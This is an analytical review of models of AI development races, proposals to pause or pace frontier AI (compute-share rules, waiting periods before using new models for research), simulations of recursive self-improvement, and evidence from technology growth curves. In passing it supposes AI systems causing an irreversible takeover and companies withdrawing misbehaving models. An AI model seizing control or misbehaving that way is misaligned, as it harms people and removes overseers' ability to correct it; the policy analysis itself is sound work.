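Lower enmity always reduces the risk, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust and merging projects. Adding teams usually increases the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks with safety, and the winner from a large field is unlikely to be weak. When enmity (e) is 0.5 and the importance of capability (µ) is 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%.

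Surprisingly, the modeled race is safest when teams don't know their own capabilities or their rivals'. A team that learns it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes risks to stay ahead.

In this model, teams choose how careful to be, but they can't stop, and somebody always builds the AI. The model contains no dates. It is therefore relevant to Buterin's claim about direction, but it assumes his claim about arrival.

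### What later models change

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that restriction. Two states choose between pausing and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both race if they think a catastrophe would do little harm, and both pause, without needing an agreement, if they think the harm would far outweigh the value of victory. In between, there can be a stag hunt, in which each state prefers to pause only if the other does, or a lopsided case in which the leader pauses while the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence widens the range in which pausing makes sense, because neither state can count on winning by racing.

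Aguirre co-wrote the paper, and his institute has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe. A bigger reason for caution is that a state that "pauses" in the model accepts a handicap in exchange for full safety but can still win, which sounds more like careful development than a halt.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, splitting an industry into more firms moves resources towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

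*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the pace of AI development with three labs that divide their compute among customers, safety and research that makes AI more capable. When the labs race, they go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that would serve them best, this takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%.

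The gap comes from what each lab counts. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers cumulative hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

A cumulative hazard of H means a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H). N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and π the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With N = 3, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.0825. Under a common rule, the hurdle is r, or 0.0025, because the labs count the whole hazard and no lab gets a head start.

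If one lab alone slows to the common pace, its rivals cut research from 50% of their compute to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. If every lab raises the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 25%, racing becomes less dangerous, so the labs race harder and the risk falls only to 54%. Gan therefore expects labs to race as fast as before under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

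These figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that the labs would put half their compute into research. The model assumes that labs race, so it can't show that they will. It also relies on safety researchers learning more over time. Without that learning, even the common rule would not slow anything down.

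*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gets more hopeful results by letting two firms watch each other and change speed at any moment. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and a firm's top speed of 1. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety, and "pacing" means keeping level with it. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate β.

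| Danger of a race (effective hazard) | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing |
| Between the two thresholds | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing |

At low danger, racing is also the outcome both firms prefer, because they lose only their profits in a disaster. The conflict is then between the firms and everyone else. The middle row resembles a stag hunt. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, two firms that are level get 0.40 each if both pace and 0.34 each if both race, but a firm that slows while its rival races regardless only falls behind.

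Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. If the safe pace is half of full speed and one developer secretly works at full speed for six months, it gains a lead worth three months of work at full speed. Its rival can then start racing too, but may never catch up. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their unreleased models.

Armstrong and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion about information because their teams choose only once. A team that learns about its rivals can use the knowledge only to decide how much risk to take, whereas firms that can respond to each other can also use it to make promises credible. Inspections therefore seem more useful as part of an agreement than as a way for competitors to learn how close the race is.

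People may not behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice always earns more in the current round but raises the player's chance of losing everything at the end, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), in which language models play the same game. People who fell behind made the unsafe choice more often, as the models would suggest. But the data did not support the planned comparison between levels of risk, which counts somewhat against theories in which greater danger brings restraint. The experiment is only a weak test of those theories, because a reckless player could not ruin anyone else.

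### Stable but avoidable

In the middle row of Fudenberg and Koh's model, the same two firms, with the same technology and the same profits at stake, could race for ever or pace for ever. If they were racing, neither could gain by slowing down alone, but the race would still have been avoidable. A model can establish this possibility by logic, without any data about AI.

Which game the real developers are playing depends on payoffs that nobody has measured. Nobody knows whether American and Chinese leaders would rate a world led by the other side above or below 11 points out of 100, or whether they would agree about the danger. Gan's results also depend on the assumed risk. If a full-speed race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a racing lab's hurdle falls from 33 times the common rule's to about 7 times. Any game-theoretic argument that a race must continue therefore rests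 on guesses about what the players want and believe.

### Slowing alone and slowing together

Carlsmith separates restraint that one actor can exercise alone from restraint that needs several. A developer with a lead can "burn" it, spending the extra time on safety without falling behind. Any developer can also drop out, and perhaps publish safety research for those who remain. Neither option requires permission or a new authority. But a three-month lead gives a developer only three extra months for safety work, and the developers who stay in the race still pose the danger that worried the one who left.

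Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about governments restraining companies even within their own borders, but thinks this is more likely to work than restraint between countries. A regulator could require each company to show that its next system is safe, much as aviation authorities do with aircraft. The companies could keep their secrets and go on competing, and the regulator wouldn't need to build any AI.

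Hostile countries have no neutral regulator to trust. If the United States had to explain a new system to inspectors, some of whom worked for China, it would expect its methods to leak. The leak could speed up any secret project, which would shorten the extra time the agreement was supposed to provide.

Governments can monitor compute, because a few companies make the most advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide, but they can't easily monitor ideas. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow this progress, but AI that does research could speed it up again. Carlsmith thinks controls on compute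 could hold for a few years but doubts they could hold for decades.

Even a perfectly enforced pause does harm if safe superintelligence would save lives. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the annual risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at roughly 0.1%. On those figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points if one counts mainly future generations, or about 1 percentage point if one counts mainly people alive now. Carlsmith expects the early years of a pause to pass this test easily. Later years might not, so requiring near-certainty of safety before anyone resumes could do more harm than good.

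### Objections to a pause

The most common objection to a pause is that it would give less careful people the lead. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* cites the blogger Scott Alexander's worry that safety advocates would mostly slow the United States. This is a strong argument against stopping alone, but a weaker one against an agreement. Carlsmith accepts that even an agreement could reduce democracies' lead, particularly if they had to share secrets to get new systems approved, and thinks safety advocates have been too reluctant to admit this.

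*Pause from behind losing heroically* proposes that the developers who are behind pause first. A leader whose rivals have all paused can win slowly and safely, and can speed up again if any of them resumes. It may be willing to slow down even if it thinks the danger is modest. The difficulty is persuading the laggards, because the players who were behind in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment were the most inclined to take risks.

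Another objection is that a pause creates an overhang, in which chips and ideas pile up, so that capability jumps when the pause ends. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do, and quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. If a 12-month halt began when a milestone was 12 months away, the milestone would arrive about 7 months after the halt ended. The halt would have delayed it by only about 7 months, and progress would be faster when the milestone arrived than without the halt.

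That is a real drawback, but it doesn't show that pausing is worse than carrying on. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* points out that the objection relies on the assumptions that people know roughly where the dangerous level is, that the jump would carry them past it, and that they would learn much more about safety from stronger models than they could during the wait. A pause that also slowed the building of data centres, as Buterin suggested in November, would let less compute accumulate. Carlsmith prefers rules that developers would have to satisfy at each new level of capability, instead of a single date on which the race resumes. Such rules would limit the jump, but not the number of chips that accumulate.

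Carlsmith worries most about the objection that global restraint could concentrate power. Countries might merge their AI projects into one, or the strongest might use AI-powered weapons to force the rest to comply. Either could produce the permanent rule by a few that MacAskill and Hanson argued about. Carlsmith replies that an unrestrained race can also leave one company or government dominant, and that a restraint regime could divide oversight among several bodies whose powers expire on a set date.

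A long pause takes much more power to enforce than a short one. For a pause of a few years, inspectors might need to watch only chip factories and large data centres. To stop secret research for decades, they would have to know what programmers everywhere were working on, and Carlsmith finds that much surveillance frightening in itself.

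## Simulations of AI that speeds up AI research, and of slowing it

A pause of a few years could achieve a lot or very little, depending on how much AI systems take over their own development. Companies already use AI models to write code and run experiments for the next models. If AI did all of that work, each improvement would help produce the next, a loop researchers call recursive self-improvement. Economists and forecasters have modeled this loop, and one group has used its model to simulate rules that would slow it.

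### A loop with one parameter

Software efficiency is the amount of useful AI work a company gets from a given quantity of compute. When it doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers. But research also gets harder, because people tend to find the easy improvements first. The parameter r compares these two effects. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

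Suppose that AI does all the research and compute stays fixed. Each doubling of efficiency then needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before it, but the AI workforce is twice as productive. The new doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

times as long as the last one. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 4 months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
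|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Takes twice as long | 341 years |
| 0.8 | Takes 19% longer | About 8 years |
| 1 | Takes the same time | 3 years and 4 months |
| 1.2 | Takes 11% less time | About 2 years |
| 2 | Takes 29% less time | 13 months |

At r = 2, the doublings take 4 months, 2.8 months, 2 months, 1.4 months and so on. These add up to 4/(1 − 0.707), or 13.7 months, so the model fits infinitely many doublings into the first 14 months, which is impossible in reality. The eleventh doubling would take about four days, while companies need months to train a new model from scratch. At best, the formula describes how such an explosion would begin.

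Growth is exponential only if r is exactly 1. The growth rate falls over time if r is below 1 and rises without limit if r is above 1. So once AI does the research, the steady exponential in Buterin's sentence is the borderline case, although growth with r close to 1 could look exponential for years.

Rising compute, which is outside the loop, can also keep growth exponential. If r is below 1 but companies keep doubling their compute at regular intervals, software efficiency settles into steady exponential growth, doubling r/(1−r) times for each doubling of compute. That is once if r is 0.5 and four times if r is 0.8. Halving the growth rate of compute would eventually halve the growth rate of efficiency. This growth would therefore depend on people continuing to build data centres, and a government that limited construction would slow it. If r is above 1, the loop could accelerate even if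 nobody built another data centre.

### How large is r?

Researchers estimate r by comparing past growth in research effort with past growth in efficiency. If effort doubled twice while efficiency doubled three times, r would be 1.5. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded from such evidence that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Much of the probability is above 1, but the ranges also extend below it.

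The essay warns that the data on both effort and efficiency are very imperfect, and that small mistakes matter a lot. If research effort in the example above had really doubled four times, because each researcher also had better tools and more computers, r would be 0.75, and progress would gradually slow instead of exploding. The data also come from human research at a time when compute was growing quickly. An AI workforce on fixed compute might get different returns, and r could fall as the remaining ideas become harder to find.

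*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a follow-up to Eth and Davidson's analysis, describes superintelligent researchers that each think 120 times as fast as a human, but it calls its own model "extremely basic" and expresses little confidence in the specific numbers. That caution seems right, because nobody can yet say with confidence whether the parameter is above or below 1.

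### Whether scarce compute would break the loop

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas as well as to run on. If their number grows while compute stays fixed, each has less compute for experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, the same kind of quantity that determined whether clean energy could displace dirty energy in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues. With equal weight on labour L and compute C, a standard formula for research output is

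(½ × L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × C^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity. Suppose L and C both start at 1, and the AI workforce then grows a thousandfold while compute stays the same. If σ is 2, research output rises about 266-fold. If σ is 0.5, output almost doubles, and adding more researchers would never make it fully double.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports opposite answers from two versions of its analysis. In the baseline version, labour and compute were strong substitutes, so the loop of AI speeding up AI research could continue. The other version assumed that progress depends on experiments near the size of the most advanced models, which need more compute as those models grow. In that version, labour and compute were strong complements, so scarce compute would stop the explosion. The data are too limited to choose between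 the versions.

The disagreement is over whether experiments on small models show what will work in large ones. Eth and Davidson considered two obstacles, the expense of experiments and the months it takes to train a model, and thought there were possible ways around each. An obvious one is to use smaller models, which helps only if the results carry over.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that, besides a shortage of compute for experiments, research could also be slowed by shortages of compute for running AI researchers, compute for training new models, and human labour for whatever AI still can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) considers only the shortage of human labour. In its model, better technology makes AI labour cheaper and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If people must do a tenth of the work and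 AI finishes the rest instantly, research can go only ten times as fast, and cheaper AI would not help. Cutting the human share to a hundredth would raise the limit to a hundred times.

In August 2026, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, wrote that bottlenecks or diminishing returns might keep capabilities growing only at the current rate even as AI takes over more of the research. If so, automation would sustain exponential growth without speeding it up. In November, the evaluation group METR reported from inside Anthropic that progress there had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, and that it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which outsiders would most need to see.

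### Simulating a slowdown

The AI Futures Project, whose scenario supplied the 18 months in Gan's model, combines these effects in its AI Futures Model. Capability in the model depends on the total compute a company has used for training, multiplied by its software efficiency. Efficiency rises with research effort, which comes from people, AI labour and compute for experiments, and each further gain is harder than the last. More capable AI contributes more research, which raises efficiency further. The forecasters run the model many times, drawing a value for each uncertain quantity from a wide range, and report the median result.

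The results usually concern three milestones. An Automated Coder can do all of a company's software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher can automate AI research completely. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI can do nearly all white-collar work.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* used the model to compare rules that the American government could impose. One would make companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. The publication requirement is meant to help with enforcement. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes AI more capable, but a company has little reason to do capability work that it must publish, because it would be paying for research that also helps its rivals. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated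 data from outside, since either could make serving customers a way to advance AI research.

The simulation applies this rule once companies reach the Automated Coder. It assumes that they spend the remaining 5% of their compute on capabilities, and that the published safety work advances capabilities as much as another 5% would, for a total equivalent to 10%.

Such a cut slows progress less than proportionally. In one set of runs of a modified version of the model, a company that lost nine-tenths of its research compute moved through the same range of capabilities about six times as slowly, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. The slowdown is less than tenfold partly because the company takes longer to reach each level and so has better software when it gets there. If going from the Automated Coder to the Top-Expert-Dominating AI took 18 months at full speed, a sixfold slowdown would make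 it take nine years. But those runs kept compute constant after the cut, and the August rule would often cut less than nine-tenths. For example, a company that would otherwise have spent half its compute on capabilities would lose only four-fifths of that half.

The rule changes AI's direction as well as its pace, because it moves compute from building the next model to using the current one. Fist and Khan make a similar case for limits on automated AI research, which they argue need not slow innovation overall if companies use the freed staff and compute to spread existing AI to other fields.

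### Making AI research wait for older models

Another rule in the August proposal would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. They could keep building better models, but would have to wait before using them to build others.

A simple version of the loop shows how such a rule works. With r = 1 and no rule, growth continues at a constant rate g. With a waiting period of L months, today's research depends on the models of L months ago, so the new growth rate γ satisfies

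γ = g × e^(−γL)

| Doubling time with no rule | With a 3-month wait | With a 9-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 13.9 months | 17.2 months |
| 4 months | 5.7 months | 8.4 months |
| 1 month | 2.4 months | 4.3 months |

With a nine-month wait, slow growth takes less than 50% longer, but the fastest growth in the table takes more than four times as long. The AI Futures Project thinks this could make the rule easier to agree on, because people who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly should expect the rule to have little effect. Companies might also release models to the public before using them internally for research, giving everyone else more time to react.

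The nine-month rule allows faster progress than the compute rule at low levels of capability and slower progress at high levels. The AI Futures Project thinks delay is more valuable late in the process, because moving too fast is more dangerous then and the available AI can help more with safety research and government. An extra month is probably more useful if the available model can find flaws in its successor.

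The argument is weaker if nobody can tell when the late stage has begun. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that people can't date the critical period precisely, and that a pause that ends before that period begins might give them no more time during it than they would have had without the pause, or even less. It favors measures that a regulator can adjust, such as a limit that rises over time or a tax with a variable rate. The nine-month rule partly adjusts itself, since it slows growth more when growth is fast.

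Readers of the AI Futures Project proposal objected that capabilities would build up without real-world evidence of how the models behave, and that the end of training is hard to define. Companies often keep improving a model after its main training run, so a rule that restarted the waiting period with every adjustment would be much stricter than one that didn't. Auditors would also have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

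The August proposal also included a limit on risk itself, enforced by independent assessors with access to the companies. In its example, each of three companies could run a risk of roughly 1% a month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. At that rate, the combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months. The proposal called this threshold enormously high, but the same example put the chance of takeover at 75% if the companies raced at full speed.

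A good assessor could reward a company for withdrawing a misbehaving model, which a limit on compute would not do. But the companies would press the assessors for favourable results, and it would be hard to prove that a judgement was biased. By December the group was arguing against this kind of pacing for now.

### How six weeks became two or three days

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Eli Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that, in the group's modelling, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

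The estimate is so low mainly because the company's other research continues. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a company's total training compute grows fourfold a year and its software efficiency tenfold. In six weeks without training, it would lose compute equal to about 17% of what it had accumulated by the start of the pause. Without the pause, its total after eighteen months would have been eight times the starting amount, so the lost compute is only about 2% of that total. Capability as the model measures it is growing 40-fold a year, so the company makes up a 2% shortfall in about two days. If dangerous capabilities were only a year away, making up the shortfall would take a little over four days.

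These growth rates are not Lifland's, but the calculation shows how a long interruption can cause only a short delay. It multiplies all past training compute by today's software efficiency, as if new algorithms could improve old training runs without more compute. A company has to use compute again to benefit from a new training method, so the calculation understates the importance of a training delay. Lifland thinks two to three days is slightly too low. The figure also measures only the delay to capabilities, and the safety and security work done in those six weeks could be useful even if the delay were zero.

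Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also announced that, as an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that, if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two weeks and the Top-Expert-Dominating AI by about four. The 14-day wait therefore has a larger effect than the six weeks in the simulation, because it applies to every new model and so slows the loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

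Amodei proposed a law requiring a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend substantially. He presents this as a speed limit. AI already does many routine jobs in AI research, and a waiting period lets that continue while preventing models from building their successors one after another with no time for anyone to examine them. Lifland estimates that the rule would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and the Top-Expert-Dominating AI by three and a half to five months. He calls the assumptions generous, because they have the rule start in January 2027 and cover even small improvements to a model. If small improvements were exempt, companies might split a large one into many small ones.

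Both waiting periods delay the later milestone by nearly twice their own length. That makes sense if the delay compounds, because developers build each new model later and with help from weaker AI. Lifland supports a waiting period but wants one longer than 60 to 90 days. The August proposal's nine months is at least three times as long as that range.

### Equations and guesses

Some of these findings would hold even if the numbers changed a lot. In any simulation where new AI helps to build newer AI, a waiting period is more effective when progress is fast. If research continues during a training delay, the delay sets progress back by less than its own length, unless the research depends heavily on the AI model that the company has not yet trained. These results follow from the structure of the equations, so running the simulation a thousand times adds no evidence for them. How credible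 they are depends on whether companies work the way the equations assume.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. In the paper's model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. This result depends on the assumption that compute for experiments is the input to algorithmic progress. The paper acknowledges that this contestable assumption excludes an explosion driven by software alone. Someone who believes that r is above 1 and that AI labour can replace experiments would reject the assumption and so have no reason to accept the result.

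The lengths of the delays depend much more on judgement. The AI Futures Project set the effect of experiment compute partly by asking AI researchers for their opinions, and the current speed of software progress is also uncertain. In August, team members' median dates for the Automated Coder ranged from 2027 to 2030. Lifland says the estimates for the 60-to-90-day rule are highly uncertain too. The two-month estimate is useful for comparing that rule with a 14-day one, since mistakes in the inputs would affect both, but it would be unwise to plan around it.

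The simulations also assume that companies obey the rules. A company that expected a strict rule could generate training data in advance, and one that had to wait for its newest model might put more people on the research instead. These responses could be simulated, but the modeller would have to guess how far companies would go.

### From a year to a decade

A country that slows down alone has limited time before others catch up. In August, the AI Futures Project put the American lead over China at about four to eight months. It estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and methods. American rules could therefore add about a year, or more if China adopted similar ones. Taking nine years, as in the sixfold example, would require China's agreement.

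The group had proposed such an agreement in July 2026, in *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, and the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it until the world is ready. This is close to Buterin's position, but if superintelligence would otherwise arrive in the late 2020s, Plan A would delay it by much more than the four years he discussed with Verdon.

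In the plan, the United States and China pause frontier research for a couple of years, with checks against cheating, while wider use of existing AI keeps the economy growing. Semafor's *View* compared it to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Semafor that the aim was careful analysis, not persuasion. The scenario shows what an agreement might contain, but offers no evidence that either government would sign one.

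Lifland and Amodei disagree about whether to attempt a pause. Amodei considers one infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, followed by negotiations. If the negotiations failed because China was determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

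A long agreement would also create a large overhang of chips, which would make the agreement's collapse more dangerous. To reduce this danger, Plan A proposes modifying data centres so that they can run existing models but not train new ones. It also proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which both countries would stand to lose their chips if the agreement broke down.

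## What growth curves show about control over pace

Every simulation of AI progress starts from past growth rates, but a smooth growth curve only records what happened while people behaved as they did. It doesn't show whether different behaviour would have changed the pace. Many people nonetheless think that if capability has risen along a smooth exponential through a pandemic, price wars and changes of government, individual decisions can hardly have mattered much. Testing this requires cases in which behaviour changed, and economists have looked for them in decades of data on older technologies.

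### Two laws that fit the same data

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed his forecast to a doubling every two years. In its general form, Moore's law holds that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year.

Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, had proposed a different rule in 1936. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production (the number of units ever made) doubles. The usual explanation is that people learn by doing. As a formula,

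c = c₀ × (z/z₀)^(−w)

Here c is the cost of a unit, z is cumulative production, c₀ and z₀ are their starting values, and w is a constant. If cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, w is about 0.32. The formula has no term for time, so how much cost falls in a year depends on how quickly producers add to cumulative production.

| Yearly growth in cumulative production | Yearly fall in cost | Time for cost to halve |
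|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10.3% | 6.4 years |
| 20% | 5.7% | 11.8 years |
| 10% | 3.0% | 22.6 years |
| None (production has stopped) | None | Never |

In the first row, cost falls by about 10% every year, as Moore's law predicts. But the fall is steady only because producers keep expanding output by a steady 40% a year. If they held output at its current level, cost would fall by 35% over the next ten years instead of 66%.

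In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested both laws and four alternatives on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted each law to the data available by some past date and compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind. This was because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, which makes the two laws nearly indistinguishable, as Sahal had suggested in 1979.

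Under Moore's law, cost falls with time regardless of what people do, which makes progress "inexorable", as Nagy and colleagues put it. Their data could not test this, because they had too few technologies whose production had not grown exponentially. Their example of the difference is solar panels, whose production was doubling about every three years. If it had started to double every two years instead, and cost fell by 20% per doubling, Wright's law predicts that the yearly fall in cost would have steepened from 7.2% to 10.6%, while Moore's law predicts no change. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) had the same problem. When one law's forecast was too high or too low, the other's usually was too, and by a similar amount.

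Even a clear link between production and cost would not show which caused the other, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Weapons production in the Second World War avoids this problem, because the American government ordered weapons for military reasons and not because they had become cheaper. In a 2022 study, François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and J. Doyne Farmer used wartime records to separate the two laws, and attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to accumulated production and half to a trend over time. This suggests that smaller orders would have slowed the fall without stopping it. People may also have controlled part of the trend over time, because it would include any research that the production figures missed.

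### How far a trend can be trusted

A trend that depends on people's choices can still be a good guide to the future if those choices are steady. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how good a guide it is. They assumed that a technology's cost changes each year by its usual percentage plus a random shock, and that the shocks accumulate. They then made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each from the previous five yearly changes in cost. In the simplest version of their model, the average squared error is

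E² = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

E is the error in the logarithm of cost, K is the size of a typical yearly shock, m is the number of past changes the forecaster uses, and τ is the number of years ahead. The τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from misjudging the trend. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for shocks that partly carry over into the next year, the model fit the errors well across very different industries.

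The cost of transistors, for example, fell by about 39% a year over 38 years of data, with a K of 0.24. The formula gives a ten-year forecast of a 148-fold fall, with a typical error of a factor of 2.4 in either direction. Transistor costs fell by that factor about every 21 months, so the forecast would typically be less than two years early or late.

This is the best statistical support for taking the AI exponential seriously as a forecast. But Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, among them crude oil and nuclear electricity. That was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but it means their error rates don't cover technologies that fail to improve. The forecasts also succeeded while companies generally kept investing, so they can't show what would have happened if the companies had stopped.

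### The effort behind a steady line

Moore's law held for decades, but keeping chip density doubling every two years took more and more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, estimates that it took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. The paper measures effort by dividing chip companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

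A heated room stays at 20 degrees all winter because the boiler burns more gas on cold days. Someone who looked only at the thermometer might conclude that the boiler made no difference.

A rough calculation shows how much the extra research could have mattered. If the effort needed for a doubling depends only on how many doublings came before it, that effort rose by about 14% each time. If the industry had held research at the 1971 level, density would have doubled about ten times by 2014 instead of more than twenty-one, and the next doubling would have taken around eight years. The calculation ignores useful ideas from other fields, so the true slowdown might have been smaller. Still, with a flat research budget, growth would probably have fallen below the famous straight line within a few years.

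The industry also had to coordinate, so engineers used Moore's law as a timetable as well as a forecast. A chip factory needs lenses, chemicals and measuring equipment from many suppliers, and a better lens is of little use until the other parts are ready. From the early 1990s, the American industry published a roadmap of what each kind of supplier would have to achieve and by when. The roadmap later became international and continued until 2016.

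The roadmap shows that rival companies can agree on a pace and keep to it for two decades. But they agreed to go fast, and such an agreement needs almost no enforcement, because a supplier gains little by delivering early and loses orders by delivering late. A company that broke an agreement to go slowly could gain a great deal. The roadmap is therefore good evidence that Moore's law depended on people's plans, but poor evidence that AI companies could plan slower progress.

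AI has no official roadmap, though METR's chart of time horizons has some of the influence of one. AI companies compete over their scores on it, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in the hope that time horizons will keep growing. If investors fund this spending because they believe the trend will continue, their belief helps it continue.

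### The AI curves in late 2026

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best models at the time managed tasks of around 50 minutes. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The time horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year at the earlier rate and 10-fold at the later one.

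So the exponential has continued, but its rate has changed a lot. A determinist can point out that the rate changed in the direction that competition favours. That change is consistent with Buterin's worry about going "even faster", but not with the idea that nobody can affect the pace.

Epoch AI, a research group, finds a similar break using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning model, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. The best models' scores had been rising by 6 points a year, and have risen by 14 points a year since. According to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, each doubling of the time horizon at 80% reliability has gone with a rise of about five points on the index. By that rule, the time horizon's doubling time fell from 10 months to 4.3 months,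 close to METR's result.

The index rises in a straight line while the time horizon rises exponentially, although both describe many of the same models. Whether progress looks exponential therefore depends partly on the scale people choose. Both measures also sped up, which is more informative than the shape of either curve.

Neither measure gives a precise estimate of a given model's capability. For its January update, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that affects every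 model equally moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, in which case the slope could be wrong too.

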